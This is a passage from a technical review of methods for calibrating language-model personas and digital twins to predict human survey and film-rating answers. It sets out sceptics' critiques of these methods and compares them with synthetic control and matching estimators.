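Nobody can check the condition directly, because it concerns expected answers, and observed answers contain noise. Fan and colleagues extract the strongest patterns from each table and measure how closely they align, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a set of film ratings, the strongest pattern among people and the strongest among twins scored 0.94. The five strongest together scored 0.48, compared with 0.02 for random patterns. So the twins' patterns matched people's much better than chance, but the match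 was close only for the strongest pattern.

### Predicting film ratings

Fan and colleagues took 500 users and 500 films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They gave GPT-4.1-mini each user's ratings of 250 films and had it rate the other 250 as that user. Each film the model rated served in turn as the target, with the other 249 as calibration questions. The score is the correlation across users between predicted and real ratings, averaged over the target films.

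| Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The twins' own ratings | 0.349 |
| The same, with the user's ratings of the other 249 films added to the prompt | 0.406 |
| Each user's average rating of the other films, adjusted for the film, with no language model | 0.439 |
| Rule from the twins, with convex weights as in synthetic control | 0.444 |
| Rule from the twins, with ridge regression | 0.516 |

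The second and last rows use the same human data. Putting the ratings into the prompt helped somewhat, but using them in a regression instead helped far more. All ten methods that Fan and colleagues tried, including a small neural network and several ways of filling in the missing column directly, beat both kinds of prompt.

Some people rate everything generously. The third row shows that knowing how generously each person rates predicts ratings better than the twins did, even with the extra data in the prompt, and almost as well as the rule with convex weights. The twins therefore contribute only the rise from 0.439 to 0.516.

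In a further test that supports this reading, Fan and colleagues replaced the twins' ratings with random numbers of the same average and spread. Ridge regression's score then fell to 0.011, so its success depends on the twins. The version with convex weights scored 0.438, almost as high as with real twins, because it had become close to a plain average of each user's ratings.

Convex weights probably do worse here because they cannot be negative. If people who love a certain musical tend to dislike horror films, a high rating for the musical should lower the predicted rating for a horror film, and ridge regression allows this. In the California study, convex weights kept the estimate within the range of real states, but that benefit matters much less when the weights are on questions and the aim is to rank people.

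### Thirteen ways to build a twin

The second test used Twin-2K-500, a data set of 2,058 Americans' answers to 123 demographic, psychological and economic questions. It comes with thirteen sets of twins. The prompts for some sets include each person's full survey history, while others include only a summary or 14 demographic facts. The models are GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini Flash 2.5, and one set uses a version of GPT-4.1-mini fine-tuned on the answers of 500 participants.

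The raw twins' correlations with their humans ranged from 0.058 to 0.243. Such low scores are common. The 2025 paper *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* found an average correlation of 0.20 across 164 outcomes for twins that drew on people's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. With the best method for each set, SYN-DIGITS raised the correlations to between 0.248 and 0.299. Ridge regression was best for eight of the thirteen sets and improved on the raw twins in all of them. Convex weights did worse than ridge in every set and worse than the raw twins in three.

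The fine-tuned twins had the lowest raw score, 0.058, and the highest score after calibration, 0.299. Their lead after calibration means little, since twins that reasoned step by step before answering reached 0.296 and the standard errors are about 0.02. Still, they did as well as any other twins despite having almost no accuracy of their own, which is the best evidence that twins can be useful without being accurate. Fine-tuning may have taught the model how people's answers to different questions are related without teaching it to predict a particular person's answers.

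The content of the prompt also mattered less after calibration. With GPT-4.1-mini, twins built from the full survey history scored 0.203 before calibration, and twins built from demographics alone scored 0.141. Ridge regression raised these scores to 0.254 and 0.248. The calibration rule already uses the person's own answers, so including them in the prompt adds less.

These improvements look larger in percentages. The fine-tuned twins' correlation improved by 417%, but only to 0.299, which accounts for about 9% of the variation between people. Fan and colleagues also swap the roles of people and questions to predict a new person's answers. This version is closer to synthetic control because it finds weights on other people's twins that reproduce the new person's twin, then applies those weights to the real people. On MovieLens, it improved the correlation by 208%, but only from 0.026 to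 0.081.

For anyone who wants to know what a population thinks, a more serious problem is that a correlation shows whether the method ranks people correctly, but not whether it gets the average right. The predictions take their average from the twins, so if the twins overrate a film by half a star, the predictions will overrate it by about as much. On Twin-2K-500, the typical error of ridge regression was between 1.03 and 1.20 times the standard deviation of the human answers, depending on the set of twins. Anyone who knew the true average could have done better by predicting it for everyone. On MovieLens the figure was 0.96, only slightly better than predicting the true average.

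### How human are the relations?

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tests the premise that personas' answers relate to one another as human answers do. The researchers gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys. Opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated among the personas as among the people. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the personas' answers as in the people's.

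The newest and strongest of the three models, GPT-6.1-Sol, was the worst on both measures. Its results may have suffered because it answered all of a persona's questions together, while the other models answered them separately. Bang and colleagues also ran it on only one of the surveys. Still, these results give no sign that better models alone will solve the problem. Adjusting the personas' answers to match the human totals on each question reduced the excess correlation, but much of it remained.

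The row-space condition is most likely to fail in this direction, because people combine opinions in ways that the personas do not. The effect of the exaggerated relations depends on how many calibration questions the rule uses. Suppose two opinions have a correlation of 0.5 among personas and 0.2 among people. A rule with only one calibration question would predict differences between people that are two and a half times too large, but it would still rank them as well as that question allows. With many calibration questions, the rule also gives weight to questions that have little to do with the target, which makes the ranking less accurate too.

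Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, ran a test very close to what SYN-DIGITS does. They gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questions about work and organisational change as those employees. The models usually got the direction of relations right. For example, when the researchers changed a persona from an ordinary employee to a manager, the answers almost always moved in the same direction as the real difference between the two groups. But a predictor trained on the artificial employees did badly on unseen real ones. Its average R² was −0.14, compared with 0.28 for the human benchmark. A negative R² means that predicting the average for everyone would have been more accurate.

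That result is compatible with the gains on Twin-2K-500, although the two seem to conflict. An error of 1.05 standard deviations, which is typical for ridge regression there, corresponds to an R² of about −0.1. A rule can rank people somewhat better than chance and still predict their answers less accurately than a constant guess.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also compared the models with a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that reproduces how often people choose each answer and how their answers correlate. They fitted it to the answers of 163 other employees. The copula scored 0.82 on a combined measure of similarity to the human data, and the best language model scored 0.81. But the copula cannot replace SYN-DIGITS, because it needs human answers to every question it simulates. When nobody has answered the target question, researchers can at least use personas to guess how it relates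 to the rest.

### When only the totals are known

The version of SYN-DIGITS for totals is a weighted persona ensemble with an addition. Alongside the personas, Fan and colleagues put one *dummy atom* in the pool for each answer option. A dummy atom is an imaginary respondent who always chooses the same option, so with five options there are five of them. If wᵢ is the weight on persona *i*, pᵢₖ(q) the share of its answers to question *q* that go to option *k*, and πₖ the weight on the dummy atom for that option, the predicted share is

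P̂ₖ(q) = Σᵢ wᵢpᵢₖ(q) + πₖ

The weights on personas and dummy atoms are nonnegative and together sum to one. Fitting works as it does for any persona ensemble, with an added penalty on the squared persona weights to discourage reliance on a few personas.

The dummy atoms act like the intercept in a regression. Suppose the personas have a total weight of 0.5, the dummy atom for "yes" has 0.2, and the one for "no" has 0.3. If 90% of the weighted personas favour one proposal, the prediction is 0.5 × 90% + 20%, or 65%. If only 30% favour another, the prediction is 35%. The dummy atoms shift the answers and halve the gap between the two proposals, which is useful when personas exaggerate such differences. Ordinary convex weights cannot correct an error that all the personas share, but dummy atoms can if the error is similar from question to question. Demeaned synthetic control similarly allows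 for a constant gap between a unit and its stand-in.

Dummy atoms also put weight on options that the personas never choose. Two thirds of the personas gave *Toy Story* four stars and none gave it five, but about a quarter of the MovieLens users gave it five. The human ratings therefore lay outside the personas' convex hull.

The theory for this version bounds the error on the target question. If many calibration questions share the predictive work, then apart from constants and minor terms the error is at most

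τ + Δ(people) + Δ(personas) + 1/√(mS) + 1/√n

The two Δ terms refer to a weighted combination of the calibration results that produces the target result, such as half of question 3 plus half of question 8. The bound holds for whichever combination makes the total smallest, even if nobody has found it.

- τ measures coverage. It is the mismatch that would remain on the calibration questions even with ideal weights on an unlimited supply of such personas and on the dummy atoms.
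- Δ(people) is the error of the recipe for the human population. It is large if the target question draws on opinions that the calibration questions do not touch.
- Δ(personas) is the error of the same recipe for the individual personas. If the recipe works for people but not for personas, this term is large.
- 1/√(mS) reflects randomness in the personas' answers, where *m* is the number of calibration questions and *S* the number of times each persona answers each one.
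- 1/√n reflects luck in which *n* personas ended up in the pool.

A researcher can reduce the last two terms by collecting more answers and using more personas. The fit on the calibration questions gives some idea of τ, and the personas' own answers show how well a given recipe works for them. But Δ(people) involves the human answers to the target question, which are missing, so no amount of simulation can measure it.

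### A baseline without any personas

Fan and colleagues tested this version on OpinionQA, a collection of questions from the Pew panel that P2P also used. They predicted each of 489 five-option questions from the others. The pool held 2,058 personas, each built from a short summary of a Twin-2K-500 participant and run on GPT-4.1-mini. They repeated the test with the 500 MovieLens films.

The table gives two measures of error, and lower is better for both. The cumulative discrepancy adds up the shares option by option along the scale and compares the running totals, so a miss of several steps counts more than a miss of one. Total variation is the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for the two distributions to match.

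| Ensemble (GPT-4.1-mini) | OpinionQA, cumulative | OpinionQA, total variation | MovieLens, cumulative | MovieLens, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas with equal weights | 0.335 | 0.331 | 0.416 | 0.384 |
| Personas with fitted weights | 0.278 | 0.276 | 0.271 | 0.308 |
| Dummy atoms only | 0.268 | 0.226 | 0.280 | 0.184 |
| Both | 0.178 | 0.170 | 0.184 | 0.176 |

On OpinionQA, the full ensemble's cumulative discrepancy is 47% lower than that of the equally weighted personas. Across both data sets and four measures, the reductions range from 46% to 57%. An earlier abstract of the work, for the machine learning conference ICML, gave a range of 50% to 90%.

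Dummy atoms on their own (third row) predict the same distribution for every question. On OpinionQA, they predict the same share for the third option whether it is "about right" or "not too worried". This prediction needs no language model, yet on the cumulative measure it did about as well on OpinionQA as 2,058 personas with fitted weights, and on total variation it did better.

Any persona ensemble should therefore have to beat a fixed distribution, which anyone with the totals needed to fit an ensemble can compute. Against this baseline, the full ensemble's gain on OpinionQA falls from 47% to 34% on the cumulative measure, and is 25% on total variation. On MovieLens, the gain is 34% on the cumulative measure but only 4% on total variation. The personas clearly add something on OpinionQA, but comparisons with unweighted personas make their contribution look larger than it is.

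The fitted weights support the same conclusion. The dummy atoms received an average of 53% of the total weight on OpinionQA and 37% on MovieLens. The P2P variant that predicts departures from an even split has a cruder intercept of this kind, but a fitted fixed distribution is a tougher test than an even split.

Much of the earlier work on individual respondents also omits a simple baseline, according to *When Synthetic Users Fail*, a 2026 benchmark that draws on the American General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. The benchmark compares every language model with one such baseline, a simple prediction from demographics. Unlike the fixed distribution, this prediction requires some human answers to the target question.

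### Limits and advice from the authors

SYN-DIGITS handles ratings, numbers and multiple-choice answers, but not free text. Its error bounds for individual answers cover only linear rules, so they don't apply to the neural network or to the methods that fill in the missing column directly. Fan and colleagues stress that calibration cannot fix personas whose answers are unrelated to the people they represent, as the test with random numbers showed.

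For individual answers, the recommended default is ridge regression or a close relative. Fitting and tuning a ridge rule for one new question took under a second on a single processor core. Getting the twins' answers takes most of the resources.

They see legitimate uses in piloting questionnaires and asking people fewer sensitive questions, but warn that the same tools could help someone fabricate opinion data. They want anyone who publishes calibrated results to label them as model predictions and disclose the human data and procedure used to produce them. They think consequential decisions should still be based on human data.

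## The case that human answers to the new question are still needed

The error bound for SYN-DIGITS includes one term that depends on the missing human answers to the target question. Sceptics think the response gap causes most failures of persona ensembles, which makes this term the main problem. Weights can offset the gap on old questions, but nothing guarantees that they will on a new one, so a claim about people's views on a new question needs human answers to that question.

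### What a good record can show

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) make this argument about simulated respondents in general. Researchers often show that a model reproduces some known human results, then use it in place of people on related questions. Hullman and colleagues call this approach heuristic, because only a resemblance connects the tested cases to the untested ones. Fitting weights on calibration questions is a more elaborate version of the same approach.

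Drawing on econometric work by Ludwig and colleagues, they set out two conditions that would make the substitution safe. One is that the model did not train on any of the questions, since a model that has read about a famous result can reproduce it without being able to predict anything else. This happened in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, where the twins showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stay with a preselected option) in a classic experiment but failed to reproduce the effect in a new one.

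The other condition is that the model's errors do not distort the quantity the researcher wants. For a population share, the errors on that question must average out to zero. For a difference between two groups, the errors must also be unrelated to group membership. High accuracy does not guarantee this. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but a regression on those labels was still off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

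Checking the second condition for a new question requires human answers to it, and a researcher with enough of them would hardly need the simulation. Hullman and colleagues allow a weaker claim. If a researcher defines a finite set of questions and picks test questions from it at random, the model's average accuracy on them is a fair estimate of its average accuracy on the whole set. The estimate is informative about a typical question in the set, but much less so about any particular one. A question about a product nobody has seen may not belong to any set the researcher could have sampled from.

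### Over-determination

Suchecki and Florès describe the response gap more specifically. Each of their 14,000 personas consists of 31 facts from one European's survey answers: country, nine details of the person's circumstances, and 21 ratings of personal values, such as how much they care about following traditions. No language model wrote any of these facts, so the results aren't due to the skew that model-written details can introduce.

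A hundred women who share one of these profiles exactly would still disagree about whether most people can be trusted, because the profile leaves out things such as a burglary last year. The model gives nearly the same answer for all of them. Suchecki and Florès call this *over-determination*, meaning that the profile fixes the model's answer far more tightly than it fixes a real person's. As a share of the total variation in human answers to a question, the variation that the profile leaves unexplained is 81% for people, but only 26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15% for GPT-5-mini. Asking the model again does not restore the missing variation. Changes in GPT-5-mini's answers between runs added only 12% as much variation as the profile leaves unexplained among people.

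The models' answers also depended on different parts of the profile than people's answers did. Country was the best predictor of how responsible people felt for reducing climate change. For GPT-5-mini, the persona's rating of "caring for nature and the environment" accounted for 62% of the predictable variation, compared with 25% for people. Suchecki and Florès then removed the three most influential facts for each question from the prompts. The answers became more concentrated, with the share going to the most popular option rising from 45% to 55%, so a researcher could not tell from the answers that the persona lacked relevant information.

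The prompt may account for some of this. It had the model play a "consumer", was always in English, and put the value ratings immediately before the question, which may have given them extra influence. The two models are also well behind the best current models. Commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result, because Florès founded a company that offers synthetic samples.

Over-determination can even be useful, because the typical answer is often a better guess than another person's answer. If 70% of people prefer one of two options, always guessing that option predicts a random person's choice 70% of the time, but two random people agree only 58% of the time. This may be why GPT-5.4's choices predicted a person's choices better than another person's did in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), where the model and a broadly representative sample of Americans chose between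 pairs of life stories. But a model could pass that test without being able to estimate whether the public splits 70 to 30 or 55 to 45, which is what a pollster wants to know.

### Opinions that move together

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared personas from 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. They measured *constraint*, roughly how well one of a person's opinions can be used to predict the others, in two ways. The first measure is the share of all variation that a single dimension, such as left versus right, can account for. The second is the linear dependence among all 52 answers at once.

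The personas showed substantially more constraint than the people. Controlling for demographic traits reduced constraint far more among the personas, so those traits probably produce much of the excess. The personas' answers also overemphasised the main dimension and lacked the secondary patterns found among people.

Suchecki and Florès found something similar with different questions. People's answers to their 15 questions varied along the equivalent of nearly ten independent dimensions, while each model's varied along about five. Bang and colleagues also measured excess correlations, so overly correlated opinions are one of the better-replicated faults of personas. This is a problem for the SYN-DIGITS reply that relations between questions can hold despite errors about individuals.

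### Twins that miss the average

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Tianyi Peng and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2026) reports the largest test of digital twins. The team ran 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, with a total of 1,784 Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions. They gave the same new questions to each person's twin, which had that person's earlier answers in its prompt. The team preregistered the studies and their 164 outcomes, fixing them publicly in advance.

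Accuracy in the table is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the answer scale. Correlation is calculated across people for each outcome, then averaged over the outcomes.

| Information in the prompt (GPT-4.1) | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None: random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None: the model's own answers | 0.734 | 0.080 |
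| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full set of earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins built from hundreds of personal answers were no more accurate, within statistical error, than twins built from 14 demographic facts, though their correlation was higher. Changing the model did not help much. The team also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1, with its randomness setting at zero, had the highest correlation, 0.232.

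The paper describes five distortions. The twins' answers varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They relied on demographic stereotypes. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They expressed more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts' answers did. They were also too rational, and tended to be right on factual questions that people got wrong.

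Errors in the averages are a more serious problem for ensembles than weak individual correlations. On a typical outcome, the twins' average was 0.35 standard deviations away from the people's average. A simple random sample of eight to ten people would be about as accurate. Each twin stood for one of the people in the comparison, so the composition gap was zero and the whole error was response gap. The error was also entirely response gap for Suchecki and Florès's personas, whose averages were off by 0.44 standard deviations with Gemini and 0.50 with GPT-5-mini.

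### What reweighting can still offset

Some of these faults matter less in a mixture, where differences between personas can make up for too little variety within each one. Suppose 70% of real people with a certain profile answer yes to a question and 30% answer no, but the model always answers yes for that profile. An ensemble can still produce the right total if another persona always answers no and gets 30% of the weight.

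In Suchecki and Florès's results, this happens without any weights. With Gemini, large differences between profiles mostly made up for the missing variation within them, bringing the total to 87% of the variation in the human answers, compared with about 62% for GPT-5-mini. On whether children should learn obedience, differences between profiles alone produced more variation than the human answers had in total. Weights could reduce that variation by favouring personas with middling views.

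Weighting helps much less when almost no persona gives an answer that is common among humans. About 20% of the European respondents said they were not at all interested in politics, but the models gave that answer only 0.1% of the time. In a pool of 14,000, that is perhaps 14 personas. To match the human figure, those few would need a fifth of the total weight, so their answers would also make up a fifth of the prediction on every other question.

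The average errors also vary from question to question. GPT-5-mini's personas overstated the belief that people try to be fair by 1.06 standard deviations, but were almost exactly right about life satisfaction. The dummy atoms in SYN-DIGITS can absorb a constant error, but not one that changes this much between questions.

A different problem arises when personas' opinions are more closely linked than people's. Suppose an ensemble overestimates support for a carbon tax by ten points, and the fitting procedure corrects this by moving weight from liberal personas to conservative ones. If the two groups differ as much on abortion as on the tax, predicted support for abortion rights also falls by ten points. Because people's views on the two issues are less closely linked, the same correction might justify a fall of only four points.

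Knowing the totals does not solve this, because they don't show which opinions go together. Bang and colleagues reweighted personas to match the human totals on a survey about issues such as climate and taxes. The error in the correlations between answers rose from 1.65 to 1.67 with Qwen3.8-27B and from 2.64 to 2.66 with Gemma 4, while two samples of real people differed by 1.10. However, they had already adjusted the answers to match the totals within each party, so reweighting had less error left to correct, and they built all their personas from demographics and politics. A pool designed for variety, like P2P's, might do better.

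### Asking some people anyway

The sceptics propose asking a modest number of people the target question and using the model only to make the estimate more precise. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration. P2P and SYN-DIGITS also calibrate, but with human answers to other questions.

The best-known version is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. A researcher surveys *n* people, records each answer yᵢ, and has the model predict the same person's answer, f(xᵢ), from their characteristics xᵢ. The model also predicts answers for a much larger number *N* of other profiles from the same population, x̃ⱼ. The estimate of the population average is

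(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ − λ [ (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) − (1/N) Σⱼ f(x̃ⱼ) ]

The first part is the ordinary survey result. The bracket is the difference between the model's predictions for the people surveyed and its predictions for the population, which shows whether the people surveyed happen to be unusual. The constant λ sets how much of that difference to subtract.

Suppose 52% of 200 people say yes to a proposal. The model predicts 64% for those 200 and 60% for 20,000 other profiles, so the sample seems to lean towards yes. With λ = 1, the estimate is 52 − (64 − 60), or 48%. With λ = 0.3, which would suit a model whose predictions are only loosely related to the real answers, it is 50.8%. If the model overstated support by another 15 points for everyone, its predictions would be 79% and 75%, and the correction would be the same because the subtraction cancels the shared error, which convex weights cannot remove.

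The method therefore works even with an inaccurate or biased model, provided that the surveyed people and the additional profiles represent the same population and the model did not train on these data. With a well-chosen λ and a large enough sample, the result should be at least as precise as the survey alone.

The precision it adds depends on *r*, the correlation between predicted and real answers across people. When *N* is much larger than *n* and λ has its best value, *n* human answers combined with the predictions give about the same precision as n/(1 − r²) human answers alone. With the twins' average correlation of 0.20, 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 1,040. With the 0.28 that Suchecki and Florès found for Gemini, they are equivalent to about 1,085. Reaching 2,000 would take a correlation of 0.71. Weak individual correlations therefore severely limit the gain in precision here,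 although they hardly matter for an ensemble.

Results in practice have been similarly modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and colleagues that added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combination was worth at most 11,275 human decisions. Krsteski and colleagues gained up to 14% on two large social surveys, using 100 human answers. Better models might help, but people's answers are hard to predict from anything, partly because the same person often answers differently on another day. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human data to correct the model would be just as happy using the human data alone, and at these gains many would be.

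### When nobody has answered yet

But prediction-powered inference needs human answers to the target question, so it cannot help when there are none. A firm with hundreds of product ideas cannot survey customers about all of them, and nobody can ask the public of 1995 a new question. P2P and SYN-DIGITS seem most useful in such cases.

The sceptics reasonably suggest that the firm use the model to screen the ideas and then ask people about the most promising. Hullman and colleagues see value in this but warn that the rankings will be coarser than they look. They cite Cui and colleagues' replication of 156 experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. With that many false positives, the screen could pass most of the bad ideas along with the good ones and save the firm little money.

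A small survey can also be as accurate as an ensemble. When half the public chooses an option, a random sample of 17 people typically misses that share by 12 percentage points, which was P2P's average error with Gemini 2.0 Flash. If a researcher can reach even 50 suitable people, the case for relying on an ensemble alone is weak.

Unlike present opinion, past opinion can no longer be surveyed, so sceptics can say that nobody will ever know whether an ensemble's estimate of opinion in 1995 was right. But nobody can observe cigarette sales in a California without Proposition 99 either, and strictly requiring the missing observations would rule out synthetic control too. Economists who accept that method do so because they have reasons to expect a good match to continue and can test it in places where no law changed. The sceptics have shown that a good fit on old questions cannot replace such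 evidence, but not that persona ensembles could never provide it.

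## Can averaging the wrong people give the right answer?

An ensemble can match a population on every calibration question even if its personas resemble nobody in that population. P2P and synthetic control both depend on this. Synthetic control, for example, may reproduce a middle-income region by averaging a rich one and a poor one. Whether the match extends to the target question depends on how answers to that question vary with answers to the calibration questions.

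### Extrapolation and interpolation

Kellogg, Mogstad and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Matching and Synthetic Control to Tradeoff Biases From Extrapolation and Interpolation*, split the error of any weighted average into two parts. Write x₁ for the characteristics of the unit of interest, xᵢ for those of donor *i*, and γ(x) for the expected outcome of a unit with characteristics *x*. Leaving noise aside,

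γ(x₁) − Σᵢ wᵢγ(xᵢ) = [γ(x₁) − γ(Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ)] + [γ(Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ) − Σᵢ wᵢγ(xᵢ)]

The first bracket is extrapolation bias, which arises when the mixture's average characteristics differ from those of the unit of interest. The second is interpolation bias, the gap between the outcome of a single unit with those average characteristics and the average of the donors' outcomes. The second bracket is zero if outcomes are linear in the characteristics.

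Averaging people to match someone's characteristics can give the wrong outcome when the outcome doesn't change linearly with those characteristics. In *Cautionary Tales on Synthetic Controls in Survival Analyses*, Curth, Poon and colleagues (2023) study models in which survival time rises exponentially with a patient's characteristics. Suppose patients with a health score of 0 live one more year, those with a score of 1 live 2.7 years, and those with a score of 2 live 7.4. A researcher could predict survival for someone with a score of 1 by averaging a patient who scores 0 and one who scores 2. Their average score is 1, but their average survival is 4.2 years, which is 1.5 years too long.

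The usual alternative, matching, uses only the one or few most similar donors. A patient with a score of 0.8 would live about 2.2 years, so matching to that patient gives an error of only half a year. But if the only donors score 0 and 2, matching to either one gives a worse prediction than averaging them. Curth and colleagues likewise find that synthetic control can beat matching when no close match exists.

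Kellogg and colleagues also derive limits on the two biases. If the outcome changes by at most *c* for each unit of distance between characteristics, then

|extrapolation bias| ≤ c ‖x₁ − Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ‖

|interpolation bias| ≤ c Σᵢ wᵢ‖x₁ − xᵢ‖

where the double bars stand for distance and the second limit assumes that the mixture matches x₁ exactly. Synthetic control chooses weights to minimise the first limit and so risks interpolation bias. Matching minimises the second and risks extrapolation bias. Spruk (2026), in *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit*, assigns the two labels the other way round when summarising this work, but the derivation leaves no doubt about which is which.

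One of their simulations shows the problem using Spanish regional economic data. They applied synthetic control to Rioja as if an event had happened there, though none had. The method built its stand-in mainly from two regions whose GDP per person was quite different from Rioja's, and gave no weight to a region that had tracked Rioja closely. The stand-in fitted the earlier years well but predicted the later ones badly. They picked this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

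### A population of centrists

For a persona ensemble, the characteristics are the answers to the calibration questions. Suppose everyone in a population is a centrist who says yes to higher taxes and to stricter gun laws, each with probability 0.5. The target question is whether the parties should compromise more often, and 80% of centrists say yes. The persona pool contains only partisans. Half always say yes to both calibration questions, and half always say no to both. Only 20% of each group want more compromise.

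| | Higher taxes | Stricter gun laws | More compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The population (all centrists) | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Partisans in favour of both | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Partisans against both | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| The two kinds of partisan in equal parts | 50% | 50% | 20% |

An even mixture of partisans exactly matches both known totals on the calibration questions, so it has no extrapolation bias. It predicts that 20% want compromise when 80% do, and this entire 60-point error is interpolation bias.

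These personas may imitate real partisans perfectly, in which case there is no response gap either. The error is a composition gap, but reweighting can't fix this one because the pool has no centrists.

Adding a centrist persona makes the right answer possible without making it any more likely. If the centrist gets weight *c* and the two kinds of partisan share the rest equally, the ensemble still says yes 50% of the time to both calibration questions, whatever the value of *c*. Its prediction for the target is

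0.8c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.2 + 0.6c

so every prediction from 20% to 80% fits the known answers equally well.

Something other than the data then has to determine the weights. SYN-DIGITS penalises squared persona weights, which favours spreading them evenly. With one persona of each kind, and ignoring the dummy atoms, each would get a third of the weight and the prediction would be 40%. With ten partisans of each kind and one centrist, each persona would get 1/21 of the weight and the prediction would fall to 23%, even though the population is the same, because the researcher wrote more partisan personas.

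### When averaging is exact

Averaging people can still work, because a population's answer to a question is the average of its members' answers. If each persona answered exactly as real people of its type do, and the weights were the true shares of those types, the ensemble would be right on every question, however irregularly opinions varied from type to type. In the example, a weight of 1 on the centrist gives 80%.

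Persona ensembles have an advantage over synthetic control here, because they have true weights to find. Synthetic control has none, since California does not consist of one third Utah and a quarter Nevada. A population is made up of people of various types, and the true weights are each type's share of the population, although the calibration totals may not reveal those shares.

The wrong weights can also give the right answer if, for every type of person, the answer to the target question is the same linear combination of the answers to the calibration questions, plus a constant. Then, if the personas are accurate, any weights that sum to one and match the calibration totals will also match the target. The error bound for SYN-DIGITS uses a linear relationship of this kind. The example has no such relationship. Both kinds of partisan give the same answer to the target question, so a straight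 line through them would put centrists at 20% too.

Wang and colleagues ran a simulation in which averaging the wrong personas worked very well. They had GPT-4o personas answer the trust-in-science survey, then combined a random selection of them, with random weights, into an artificial population. They removed those personas from the pool and used the remaining ones to predict the population's answers. Ten substitutes explained 93% of the variation in the held-out answers, and larger pools explained up to 99%.

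But this was an easy test, because the substitutes and the population came from the same model and the same batch of personas, and so probably covered much the same range of views. Answers from a single model also tend to vary along few dimensions, which makes weights fitted to some questions more likely to work for the others. The simulation shows that P2P does not need the exact personas that generated the data, but it cannot show that personas can replace people whose opinions combine in ways the model does not reproduce.

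### Preferring personas close to the population

When many mixtures fit, one remedy is to prefer those made of similar units. Abadie and L'Hour (2021), in *A Penalized Synthetic Control Estimator for Disaggregated Data*, add a penalty for the distance between each donor and the unit of interest. The weights, still convex, minimise

‖x₁ − Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ‖x₁ − xᵢ‖²

With λ close to zero, this is ordinary synthetic control, except that the penalty breaks ties between mixtures that fit equally well. It becomes matching to the single nearest donor when λ is very large.

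In the example, the population's calibration answers are (0.5, 0.5). The centrist persona gives the same answers, so its distance is zero. Each partisan's squared distance is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Every value of *c* fits perfectly, so only the penalty, 0.5λ(1 − *c*), determines which value is chosen. The penalty is smallest when *c* is 1, so any positive λ puts all the weight on the centrist and gives the correct prediction of 80%.

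Now suppose the population really is half one kind of partisan and half the other. The calibration totals are still 50% and 50%, so the penalty again puts all the weight on the centrist, giving a prediction of 80%. But the truth is now 20%, which the unpenalised mixture of partisans would have predicted correctly.

Using the penalty therefore means assuming that the population's members resemble its average. That may be reasonable for a single patient or a small region, but it is a poor assumption about a divided electorate. With a large λ, the ensemble shrinks to the single persona whose answers are closest to the average, which is a version of the representative agent that P2P was meant to improve on.

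Abadie and L'Hour designed the penalty for data with many treated units, each of which gets its own synthetic control. Similarly, a survey researcher could fit a separate mixture of personas to each respondent and then combine the mixtures. A partisan respondent would be close to a partisan persona, so the penalty would no longer pull everyone towards the centre. Hu and colleagues do something similar by pairing personas with real people based on their questionnaire answers. Fitting each respondent separately requires individual records and many answers from each person. With only the two questions in the example, half of the centrists would by chance answer yes twice or no twice, exactly as a partisan would.

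Kellogg and colleagues propose a different compromise, matching and synthetic control (MASC), which takes a weighted average of the two methods' estimates. It sets the weights by fitting both methods to the earlier years of the pre-period, checking their predictions for later years, and repeating this from several starting points. In a test on Spanish regions where no event had occurred, MASC had a lower mean squared error than matching, synthetic control or the penalised method. The penalised method usually gave the same result there as ordinary synthetic control.

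Survey questions have no time order, but a researcher could hold out some calibration questions for the same purpose. In the example, this would not distinguish the partisans from the centrist, because they all predict the gun question perfectly when fitted to the tax question, and vice versa. Testing can favour one mixture over another only if some calibration question separates centrists from partisans in the way that the target does.

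### Which answers go together

A better remedy in this case is to use the share of people who say yes to both calibration questions, which the separate totals don't show. That share is 25% among centrists, if each answers the two questions independently, and 50% among an equal mixture of partisans. A researcher who knows the share for the population can add it to the fitting problem as though it were another question.

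The ensemble's share of people who say yes to both is 0.25*c* + 0.5(1 − *c*). If the human share is 25%, *c* must be 1 and the prediction is 80%, while a share of 50% requires *c* = 0 and gives a prediction of 20%. A share of 40% gives *c* = 0.4 and a prediction of 44%, which is what a population with 40% centrists would answer. Matching this share works for both united and divided populations, unlike the distance penalty.

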